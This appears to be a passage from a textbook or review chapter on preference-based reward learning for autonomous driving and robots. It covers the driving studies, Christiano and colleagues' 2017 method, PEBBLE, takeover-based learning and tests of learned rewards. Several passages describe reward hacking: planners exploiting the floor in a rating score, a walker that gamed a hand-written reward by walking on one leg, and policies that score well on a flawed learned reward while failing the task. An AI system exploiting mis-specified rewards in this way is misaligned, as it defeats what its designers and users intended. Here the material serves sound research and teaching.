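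The participants may have agreed about driving because Biyik and colleagues had told them all that the aim was safe and efficient driving, and the four features left them little to disagree about. The same ten people also taught a simulated robot to toss an object, and were free to choose which of two baskets to aim for. Their learned rewards for this task fell into four groups. For example, some wanted the far basket but would settle for the near one, while others would rather overshoot than hit the near one. So the method can detect differences between people when the task and the features allow for them.

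### Answers that accept a collision

Two of the ten participants had somewhat different driving preferences from the rest. One preferred colliding with the other car to leaving the road. The second mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. The learned weights for these two people were also less certain.

A designer should not treat all such answers as noise or accept them all as the customer's wishes. The person who saw near misses had misread the picture, so the designer should mark every contact between the cars clearly and ask again. The person who chose the collision over leaving the road may have meant it, but only as the lesser evil, since the question offered no way to reject both terrible drives.

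The weighted sum makes such answers dangerous. With the features in the table, driving through the other car lowers the reward by at most the distance weight per time step, and standing still lowers it by the speed weight. If a passenger's answers make the speed weight larger, driving through an obstacle earns more reward than stopping and waiting behind it. Restricting the weights to zero or more prevents the learner from inferring that someone likes collisions, but it doesn't prevent this trade-off. Any weighted sum of bounded features gives a crash a finite penalty, which a few careless answers can reduce.

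The designer should therefore keep collision avoidance separate from the passenger's preferences. The planner can first discard every trajectory that hits something, then use the learned reward to choose among the rest. Basu and colleagues assume this separation, treating driving style as a question that arises once a car can already meet its safety constraints. The separation is also fairer, because the driver of the other car has a stake in the outcome and nobody asks for their preference.

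People can also give strange answers because the questions are strange. Katz and colleagues show a query, chosen by a learner for its information gain, in which the car either repeatedly crashes into the other vehicle or leaves the road and starts driving backwards. An answer would reveal something about the weights, but no passenger will ever face that choice.

Even a reward without such obvious faults may not be accurate enough. Sadigh studied an autonomous car that predicts a human driver's actions from a learned reward, and calculated how large an error in that reward the car could tolerate before the two cars might collide. On her scale, the limit was 0.11 during a lane change but only 0.025 at an intersection. She then used 100 comparisons to estimate how large the error might really be, and settled on a bound of 0.1. With an error of that size, the car would be safe in the lane change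 but not at the intersection, so a designer has to check the learned reward in each situation where the car will rely on it.

### Learning a feature the designer left out

Katz and colleagues suspected that the hand-written features missed real differences between drivers. They kept the four features and added a fifth, learned feature, which a neural network computes from the car's lane position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. The network has a single hidden layer of 100 units, and its output gets a weight like any other feature.

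They also changed how the learner picks its questions, so that people would see realistic driving. The learner draws many possible weight vectors from its current beliefs and looks for the pair that maximises

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu\,\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert.$$

The first term favours weights that fit the person's answers so far, the second favours pairs whose two weight vectors differ from each other, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the terms. The person then sees the best trajectory for each weight vector, so each option is a drive that somebody with plausible tastes would want.

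Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 of these queries. The researchers trained the network on the first 70 answers and used the other 30 to choose the best five of 40 training runs. They then tested the rewards on 75 further pairs, which were the same for every driver. The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the four hand-written features predicted best. The gains were generally largest for people whose preferences those features described badly.

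One driver's learned feature was highest when the car pointed straight down the road, and lower near the other car and outside the lanes. It also rose just to the left of the other car, which the researchers interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. At first the feature had the same value in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, they found that this driver preferred to be in front. The designer still has to choose the network's inputs, even if the network finds the feature itself.

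With only the hand-written features, the best trajectories were again almost identical for everyone except one participant, who had chosen many backward drives and whose car began by reversing. With the fifth feature, the trajectories differed between drivers. All of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except the trajectory for the one driver whose predictions had not improved. Katz and colleagues take the variety as a sign of better personalisation. The gains in prediction support that, but the variety alone doesn't, because networks trained on 70 answers each would probably produce different trajectories even for people with the same tastes. Letting the drivers choose between their own trajectory and someone else's would have been a better test.

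### Preferences that change with the traffic

A passenger's taste can also change during a drive. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) gives the example of someone who is happy to let another car merge, but is then annoyed by its behaviour and wants to speed up and overtake it. A learner with a single set of weights has to treat one of these preferences as a mistake. The simulator study with the 15 students had already found that how much people's preferred style differed from their own depended on the task, though it didn't track mood over time.

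Basu's model, which she calls reward dynamics, gives the passenger several modes, such as cooperative and competitive, each with its own weights. After each stretch of driving, the passenger considers how well each mode would have served them and tends to switch to the best one. For instance, if the car has just let somebody cut in, a calm passenger may think that an aggressive driver would have left no gap, and become more aggressive.

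A single comparison can't show such a switch, so Basu links several into one query, in which each pair of trajectories continues from the previous one. Learning two sets of weights also creates an ambiguity, because the learner could swap the two modes and fit the answers equally well. She resolves this by fixing the order of the parameters that control the switching, which determines which mode is which.

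In simulation, the method learned the weights for both modes, even when the simulated passengers made mistakes. Basu then tested it with people, who each rated five trajectories: the best ones for their two learned modes, the best ones for slightly altered versions of those modes, and one for random weights. Most people rated the two learned trajectories highly and the random one lowest, which is good evidence that the learned rewards suited them. But the weights of the two modes did not differ significantly for individual participants, so there is little evidence that anyone switched modes. Perhaps a short animation of a rude driver didn't annoy participants enough to change their preferences.

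### Human ratings and computed scores in 2025 and 2026

Much recent research concerns end-to-end planners, neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned trajectory. These planners can propose many trajectories for the same scene, so researchers need a way to score them. Some ask people, and others use a program that calculates the score from rules.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published a set of human ratings of driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. In a trial of the method for finding such situations, automatic filters kept 0.1% of 6.4 million miles of driving, and human reviewers then reduced this to 0.03%. At critical moments in the recordings, expert raters scored three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10. Waymo released the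 ratings for 479 recordings and withheld those for the test recordings for a public competition. Although the raters scored the trajectories rather than comparing them directly, the scores also show which one a rater thought best.

Xu and colleagues used human raters because computed scores work poorly in rare situations. One common score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) from the NAVSIM benchmark, is calculated from rules about collisions, staying on the drivable surface, time to collision, comfort and progress. The calculation requires the position and future path of everything on the road, which are hard to provide for a flock of birds. PDMS also heavily penalises leaving the road, even when that is the sensible way to avoid an accident. Measuring the distance to the recorded driver's path doesn't solve the problem either, because several different reactions may be acceptable.

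A planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo's Rater Feedback Score uses the rating of the nearest one. *NTR* (2026), which describes a driving planner, gives the distance to rated trajectory $j$ as

$$d_j = \max\!\left(\frac{|\Delta_{\text{lat}}|}{r_{\text{lat}}},\; \frac{|\Delta_{\text{lng}}|}{r_{\text{lng}}}\right),$$

where the $\Delta$s are the sideways and lengthwise errors and the $r$s are tolerances, which are larger at higher speeds. If the tolerances were one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise, a plan that was half a metre to the side and three metres behind would have a distance of 0.75. Any plan with a distance of up to 1 gets the full rating. Further away the score decays, but, as *MTR-VP* (2025) notes, it has a floor of 4.

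A planner that closely follows a trajectory rated 2 scores 2, but because of that floor, one that does something even worse scores 4 if its path is unlike any of the three rated trajectories. This matters little as long as researchers only use the score to compare planners. It would matter more if they trained a planner to maximise the score, because the planner could then raise it by replacing driving the raters disliked with dangerous driving they never saw.

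Some researchers do collect pairwise comparisons, but use them to check a finished system. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a model that generates video of what a car's cameras would see after a given action. Developers could use it as a traffic simulator. To test it, 34 raters completed 623 comparisons between its videos and those of five other models, without knowing which was which. They compared the videos on visual quality and overall preference, and separately on whether the surrounding road users responded appropriately to the car. The separate question is useful because a video can look convincing even if other drivers ignore a car that swerves into their lane.

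*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) uses human comparisons to check a rule-based script that ranks trajectories by safety. To test whether the rankings seemed reasonable, 21 people compared pairs of trajectory videos in seven scenarios. They saw the same simplified overhead view that the system was built on. This makes the test fair to the script, but neither their judgments nor the script's rankings could account for a hazard missing from that view.

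People can also judge whether a driving style is recognisable. *PersonaDrive* (Lee, 2026) generates trajectories for passengers who differ in how urgent their trip is and how much comfort they want. Twenty-one participants rated the trajectories and the passenger descriptions on a five-point scale, with averages between 4.64 and 4.84 on the first four of fifteen questions. The questions concern whether a drive looks hurried or comfortable and whether it is smooth and safe, so a participant could give a hurried drive the top rating but be unwilling to ride in the car.

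Other datasets mix human and machine judgments. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests how often a driving score agrees with human preference, using 862 pairs of trajectories. GPT-4 chose the better trajectory in each pair, and people then verified its choices. People may accept a choice they wouldn't have made themselves, so these labels are weaker evidence of what people want than independent choices would be. The researchers also removed pairs without a clear preference, where passengers' tastes are most likely to differ.

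In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), a planner learns from scored alternatives to the recorded drive in 103,263 scenes. It then proposes 64 trajectories and selects one by its predicted score. This closely resembles learning from preferences, but one of the main tests, PDMS, measures only how well the planner follows the benchmark's rules, not whether passengers would choose the same trajectory.

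All of this is research, and Waymo's ratings form a public benchmark, so we can't tell from them how the company trains its taxis. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) is closer to everyday use because it learns from moments when people took over from a driving system already in service. A takeover resembles a comparison in that the driver rejects what the car is doing and does something else. But it is harder to interpret, because the driver may have been nervous or reacted badly in a hurry, and the car's own plan might have turned out fine.

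*Improving While Deployed* compared its learned method for scoring trajectories with other methods by having each choose among the same 133 candidates, five of which were altered versions of an expert driver's recorded path. Over six seconds, the trajectory that the new method chose was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path, compared with 3.76 metres for a rule-based method and 5.00 metres for a random choice. The closest candidate was only 0.33 metres away, so the new method could still improve considerably. But this test again takes a driver's own path as the standard, and the students in the simulator often preferred to be driven in some other way.

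## Replacing hand-written features with neural networks

In Katz and colleagues' driving study, a neural network supplied one feature out of five. Christiano and colleagues had already gone further in 2017, using no hand-written features at all. Their reward model is a neural network that takes in what the machine observes and does at each moment and returns a reward. For a simulated robot, the input is its sensor readings and its action. For an Atari game, it is the last four screen images. An engineer who wants a robot to do a backflip no longer has to work out which measurements distinguish a good backflip from a bad one. But the network has thousands of parameters instead of a handful of weights, so it needs many more comparisons.

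### Three processes running at once

The method runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulation or game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The learner cuts short clips from the policy's latest trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person.
3. The learner adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

The three processes run asynchronously. The first sends trajectories to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first.

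The clips last one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or say that they can't compare them, in which case the learner discards the pair. Both options started from the same state in the two-car driving simulator, but these clips almost never do, so a person might prefer one only because the machine was already in a better position. To prevent this, the paid contractors who compared the clips were told to judge only what happened during the clip.

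Each update of the reward model changes the rewards that the policy is trained to maximize, so an algorithm that reuses old experience would learn partly from outdated rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy using its most recent attempts.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model uses the standard choice model, with the predicted rewards of each clip added up over its time steps. Let $P(A)$ be the predicted probability that the person prefers clip $A$. Let $\mu_A$ be 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and one half if they called the clips equal, with $\mu_B = 1 - \mu_A$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

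$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_A \log P(A) + \mu_B \log P(B)\big].$$

A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the model assigned the person's choice a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it assigned a probability of 0.1. Minimising the loss therefore finds the reward model under which the recorded answers are most probable. Like the maximum-margin fit, this method produces a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

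To allow for wrong key presses, Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to

$$P'(A) = 0.9\,P(A) + 0.05.$$

This probability never falls below 0.05, so no single answer can add more than about 3.0 to the loss. Without the allowance, a wrong answer about two clips whose rewards differ by 10 would add 10.

A network with thousands of parameters can also memorise a few hundred answers without learning anything general. To guard against this, the team kept some answers out of training and penalised large parameters. They adjusted the penalty so that the loss on the held-out answers stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

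### Using an ensemble to choose the clips

To get some measure of uncertainty, the team trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. The reward was the average of the models' rescaled outputs.

The learner also used the ensemble to choose queries. It drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer $A$, the variance is about 0.11. If all three give 0.5, as they do for a pair of identical clips, the variance is zero. The learner therefore passes over identical pairs, which volume removal would have ranked first.

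Disagreement is thus a rough substitute for information gain, but three models are a very small sample. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 sets of weights to represent uncertainty about just four features. If all three models make the same error about the task, their predictions agree, so the method never selects comparisons to test it.

### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to score the final policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour.

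With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, the learner did slightly better than with the true reward. The team suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. But the team ran each task only once with human answers, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks.

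The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, a random policy rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any of the game's own reward. People favoured clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their answers beat the one trained on the game's own reward. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Simulated answers brought the learner close to the results achieved with the game's own reward in BeamRider and Pong, but never in Space Invaders or Breakout. On most games, human answers worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.

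The team then taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 queries, which took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800. In Enduro, the learner needed about 1,300 queries to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them, and changes in the background still disrupted its driving. The results, presented as videos, show that comparisons can teach a behaviour nobody had written a reward for. Because the researchers answered the queries themselves, the results don't show how easily someone outside the team could do the same.

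### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method helped by removing or changing them one at a time, using a simulated teacher. On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random, which is striking because the earlier methods relied so much on choosing good queries. The team call their rule a crude approximation and say that a learner should ideally choose queries by the expected value of the answer, as *APRIL* had tried to do.

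Collecting all the answers at the start of training also caused problems. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

The team also trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because reward sizes varied widely there, which makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the team reduced every reward to its sign, neither method was consistently better.

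Clips were much more useful to the learner than single frames. Longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame. Shortening clips below one or two seconds saved people little time, because they first had to work out what was going on.

### What the change to neural networks cost

In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Riad Akrour (2024), who had led the French work on swarm robots, lists three "main concessions" that made it possible to use deep networks.

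First, the learner picks queries from stored trajectories instead of constructing them. The policy is trained only to earn reward, so these trajectories may all look alike, leaving no good query to select. Second, disagreement among three networks may be a poor measure of uncertainty. Akrour describes the networks as differing only in their random starting parameters, as in later researchers' ensembles, but Christiano and colleagues also trained each network on a different resample of the answers. Third, selection by disagreement may explore too much, because it favors any query on which the networks disagree, whether or not the answer would help the policy.

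Akrour estimates that deep methods need at least 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than the older active methods. The small wheeled robot in *Interactive Robot Education* needed five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer methods, since the older tasks were far simpler. As a point of reference, Christiano and colleagues included a task about as hard as the older ones, balancing a pendulum, among their eight robot tasks.

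The number of answers still matters a lot when fitting one person's taste. Akrour points out that Christiano and colleagues split the work among several contractors, which defeats the purpose of personalisation. He wants to use preference learning to advise farmers on planting, watering and fertilising, and expects 500 answers to be too many for that.

The older selection rules are hard to apply here because they require the best policy for each candidate reward. A computer can find that policy quickly when the reward is a weighted sum and the simulator is simple, but training a single policy with deep reinforcement learning can take hours or days. Posterior sampling normally requires two new policies per query, one for each sampled reward. Reusing the previous policy for one side of the comparison reduces this to one, but the person would still have to wait for a full training run between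 questions.

### Exploring first and reusing old experience

Researchers have mostly looked for easier ways to reduce the number of answers they need from people. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) changed what the robot does before the first question and how it uses its experience afterwards.

Since clips of an untrained robot are uninformative, PEBBLE first has the robot explore on its own for 10,000 time steps, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

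$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the robot has already visited. If that state is 2 units away, the robot earns 0.69, and if it is only 0.1 units away, the robot loses 2.3. By the time a person sees any clips, the robot has tried a wide range of movements.

PEBBLE also uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. Christiano and colleagues had avoided such algorithms because stored rewards go out of date. PEBBLE solves this by recalculating every stored reward each time the reward model changes. The robot doesn't have to repeat any movements, because only the rewards change.

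With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method performed worse than its own reinforcement learning algorithm did with the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of recalculating the rewards separately on one task, where it made a large difference, and exploration improved the result further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

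The researchers then gave answers themselves. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. A two-legged robot learned to walk on both legs from another 200. When trained on a hand-written reward, it had learned to get the maximum score by walking on one leg. These are demonstrations by the method's inventors, but practice alone can't explain the drop from 900 answers to 50.

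PEBBLE usually chose pairs whose predicted answer was closest to 50:50. On the hardest walking task, this rule and selection by disagreement both did better than random choice, but on the two easier tasks neither did. Like volume removal, a 50:50 rule gives its highest score to two identical clips. Tests with a simulated teacher hide this weakness, because a program with access to the true reward can tell two clips apart however similar they look.

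### Starting from earlier tasks

PEBBLE still needed thousands of answers for robot arms, including 25,000 to learn to open a drawer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out that a robot rarely has to learn a task in isolation. Experience opening windows and drawers, for example, should help it learn what counts as opening a door.

Their method uses meta-learning to prepare the reward model. Ordinary training would look for parameters $\psi$ that fit the earlier tasks as they stand. Meta-learning looks for parameters that fit each task well after a small adjustment:

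$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big).$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of comparisons from earlier task $i$, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards a better fit. On a new task, the learner returns to the prepared parameters after each round of answers and makes the same kind of adjustment using every answer so far from that task. A version that continued from its latest parameters did worse.

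After preparing on ten simulated tasks, the robot learned six new ones with a twentieth of the largest number of answers used for PEBBLE, which was 25,000. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all of them, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. But the robot still needed 1,250 answers, and that count excludes the comparisons used in the preparation, which a program generated from the known rewards of the ten earlier tasks.

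Hejna and Sadigh also trained simulated robots with real people's answers. Pairs of clips chosen by disagreement often looked identical to these people, since two clips might differ only slightly in the angles of the arm's joints. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and had the learner choose more of its queries at random. The prepared robot learned to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely. When the task was closing a door, PEBBLE made real progress by slamming the arm into it, whereas the prepared robot had learned during its preparation to reach for the handle first.

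To test the method on a real Franka arm, they trained policies in simulation and then transferred them. In two reaching tests, the arm stopped an average of 6 centimetres from the target, compared with 11 and 13 for PEBBLE. In two tests of pushing a block, the block ended up 19 and 6 centimetres away, compared with 28 and 17. The method was more accurate than PEBBLE but still not precise. Because all the learning took place in simulation, these results mainly show how well the policies transferred.

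Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, also use earlier tasks to prepare for new ones, but their method, ANOLE, adapts the policy. It chooses its queries by information gain and allows for wrong answers. On standard test problems, it needed substantially less feedback than the comparison methods and handled wrong answers better.

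### Asking about what the policy does now

PEBBLE keeps old trajectories and can draw clips for comparison from any of the last hundred. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this wastes feedback. A clip from early in training may be very informative about the reward as a whole, but the robot may never behave that way again. They call this problem query-policy misalignment and give the example of a robot that is trying to grasp blocks but gets advice about not harming people.

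They first demonstrated the problem with a point moving across a square towards a goal, using only eight answers. When they chose clips by disagreement, or at random from the whole history, the clips tended to come from places the current policy no longer visited. When they chose at random from only the latest trajectories, the clips came from places the policy still visited, and it learned much faster.

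QPA shortens the list of stored trajectories, usually to the last ten, and picks clips from it at random for comparison. Making only this change to PEBBLE improved its results considerably on three simulated walking and running tasks. QPA also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs. On one walking task with 100 comparisons, QPA scored 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for training with the true reward. The advantage was smaller with robot arms. QPA opened a drawer in 65% of attempts and PEBBLE in 58%, and both figures varied widely between runs.

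Hu and colleagues explain the result with an error bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error of the reward model in the situations that the current policy meets. The average error in the policy's estimated value is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count and $\alpha$ is the error from estimating the value itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1. Errors in situations the policy never meets don't appear in the formula at all. But the bound concerns only how well the learner judges its current policy. If a much better way to behave lies elsewhere, the learner needs to know the reward there too.

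Akrour describes the method as pure exploitation for this reason, and wonders whether people would find the clips hard to rank, since they all come from nearly the same policy. Hu and colleagues report that clips from a very short list can be too similar to be informative. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the robot's whole history instead made their results worse. They also tested the method with 100 answers from two people on one running task, where it again beat PEBBLE. The people could skip pairs they found too hard, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100.

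Misalignment cannot explain why selecting clips by disagreement did harm in 2017, because Christiano and colleagues already took their clips from the policy's latest trajectories. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods avoid this problem. The three networks may have disagreed most about odd clips that had little to do with the task. Active selection is much less reliable with neural networks than with a few hand-written features. Hejna and Sadigh found that it helped with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. A designer should therefore test it against random choice from recent trajectories. Random choice also saves computing time because it requires only one reward model.

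### Teaching real robots a preferred way of working

A simulated robot can practise for millions of steps while a program answers thousands of comparison queries. Real robots are slow and can break things, so researchers often start from demonstrations and then use preferences to refine the result.

In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught two robot arms to fold clothes in a particular style. Their policy is a diffusion model, a network that starts with random numbers and turns them step by step into a series of movements, guided by camera images. For each style, they collected 60 demonstrations of the preferred way to fold and 60 of a way the user doesn't want. They started from a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of a third style.

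The team compared several methods that adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of good and bad examples. RPO compares each good example with many bad ones and gives more weight to those that look similar. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each example, not pairs. The team's own method, RKO, combines KTO's labels with RPO's weighting. The scores in the table are averages over three folding styles per garment, with ten attempts per style. A complete, correct fold scores 1, and a partial fold gets partial credit.

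| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred demonstrations only | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

RKO beat plain imitation in all nine combinations of garment and style, while DPO did worse than imitation in four. But with only 20 preferred demonstrations of one trouser fold, RKO did worst of all the methods. The difference between RKO and KTO is small compared with the variation between attempts. Some of the gain over imitation may come from extra data, because the imitation policy was not trained on the rejected demonstrations. Moletta and colleagues note that such demonstrations often exist already, so a designer can use them as bad examples.

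### Treating a takeover as a preference

Other researchers infer preferences from the moments when a person takes over. If an operator grabs the controls of a robot arm, the operator's action was presumably better than the one the robot was about to take, so the robot gets a comparison without anyone answering a question.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses these comparisons to correct a common mistake in learning. Suppose an arm drifts off course, the operator steers it back, and it completes the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the whole trajectory for the success, including the drift, so the robot learns to value drifting.

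Their method, PACT, first looks for the bad stretch. A small network, trained on demonstrations, estimates from the camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. If the estimate falls shortly before a takeover, the robot was probably going wrong. PACT then compares the value that the robot assigns to its own action, $a_{\text{robot}}$, with the value it assigns to the operator's, $a_{\text{person}}$:

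$$A = \max\big(Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{person}}),\; 0\big).$$

If the robot's estimated value is 0.8 for its own action and 0.5 for the operator's, then $A$ is 0.3. PACT lowers the values the robot learns for the bad stretch by up to this amount, with the largest reduction at the end. If the operator's action already has the higher estimated value, $A$ is zero and PACT does not lower the values. Separately, PACT moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

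Liu and colleagues tested PACT on five tasks with a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations per task. Its average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also learns from takeovers but treats every step alike. The largest improvement was on assembly, the hardest task, where HIL-SERL succeeded 10% of the time and PACT 62.5%. The operator controlled the arm for 32% of the training steps with PACT, compared with 47% with HIL-SERL, and average training time was 63 minutes instead of 81.

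*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses how long a robot should keep following an operator's past corrections. It gives each situation a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the correction influences the policy. The target weight is 0.5 when the robot rates its current action as highly as the operator's, and 0.88 when it rates the operator's action 2 points higher. The target falls below 0.5 once the robot has found an action it rates higher than the operator's. Training pushes the weight towards zero in situations where nobody has intervened.

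The team compared OHP-RL with several other methods on a real Franka arm. The table shows how often the arm succeeded without help after training:

| Task | OHP-RL | SIL-RI | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 12% |

HG-DAgger only imitates the operator's corrections. SIL-RI combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and did almost as well as OHP-RL with the sandbag. The two methods differed more in a second test, where operators gave rougher corrections that moved the arm away from danger instead of back towards the right path. SIL-RI's success rate dropped from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A robot that copies these corrections learns to retreat, but OHP-RL treats them as preferences, so the robot learns mainly that its own action was worse.

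PACT and OHP-RL both reward the robot for completing the task rather than learning a reward from preferences, and the takeovers help it learn faster. Mo and colleagues found that takeovers were a poor substitute for the task reward. Without that reward, OHP-RL's success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. HACO, an existing method that learns from interventions alone, succeeded in at most 6% of attempts on any task.

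Takeovers also require someone to watch the robot throughout training, whereas people can compare recorded clips at any time. Assuming every step took the same time, PACT's operator steered the arm for about four minutes to teach it to press a button and for nearly an hour to teach it the assembly task. Christiano and colleagues answered the 900 queries for the backflip in about an hour.

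## Checking that the learned reward is the one people meant

When a passenger teaches a car through comparisons, nobody has written down the correct reward, so there is nothing to check the learned one against. Researchers use several other tests instead, and a reward can pass one and badly fail another.

### Four tests of a learned reward

A simulated teacher answers from known weights $w^*$, so a researcher can compare them directly with the learned weights $w$. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

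$$\cos(w, w^*) = \frac{w \cdot w^*}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert w^* \rVert}.$$

It is 1 when both sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores the length of the weights, which suits a reward whose scale doesn't affect behaviour. But a high value doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a car measures its speed, the gap it leaves and how much it swerves, each in units of typical variation. The passenger's true weights are $(1, 1, -0.1)$ and the car has learned $(1, 1, 0.1)$. The cosine similarity is 0.99, and the angle between the two is about 8 degrees. The car can choose between two overtakes:

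| Overtake | Speed | Gap | Swerving | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Swerving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The car swerves because the overtake multiplies a small error in the third weight by 15, a value far outside anything the passenger saw in the comparisons. Quite different weights can also lead to the same behavior. A passenger who cares only about speed and one who cares equally about speed and the gap often want the same overtake, even though their weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

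When the answers come from real people, researchers usually hold some back and test how well the learned reward predicts them, either by counting correct predictions or by averaging the log probability it gave each answer. This test wouldn't catch the swerving car. If the trajectories in each test pair differ by at most one unit of swerving, the true and learned weights give probabilities within five percentage points of each other.

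Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a learned reward can predict preferences well and still lead to poor behaviour. They trained neural-network rewards for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task that a program had answered from the true reward. They tested the learned rewards on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories, and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

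| Task | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The test comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training comparisons, but training led the policy to situations that neither set contained.

Measuring the true reward that the resulting policy earns, which Kaufmann and colleagues call the rollout method, does catch such failures. It too needs a known reward, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the learned reward was wrong or the reinforcement learning failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues separated these causes by scoring both policies with the learned reward. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored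 3.4. The reinforcement learning had therefore found a policy that scored well on the learned reward, so the learned reward was at fault. Running a doubtful policy is unsafe in medicine or on public roads, so researchers there may have to estimate its value from existing data.

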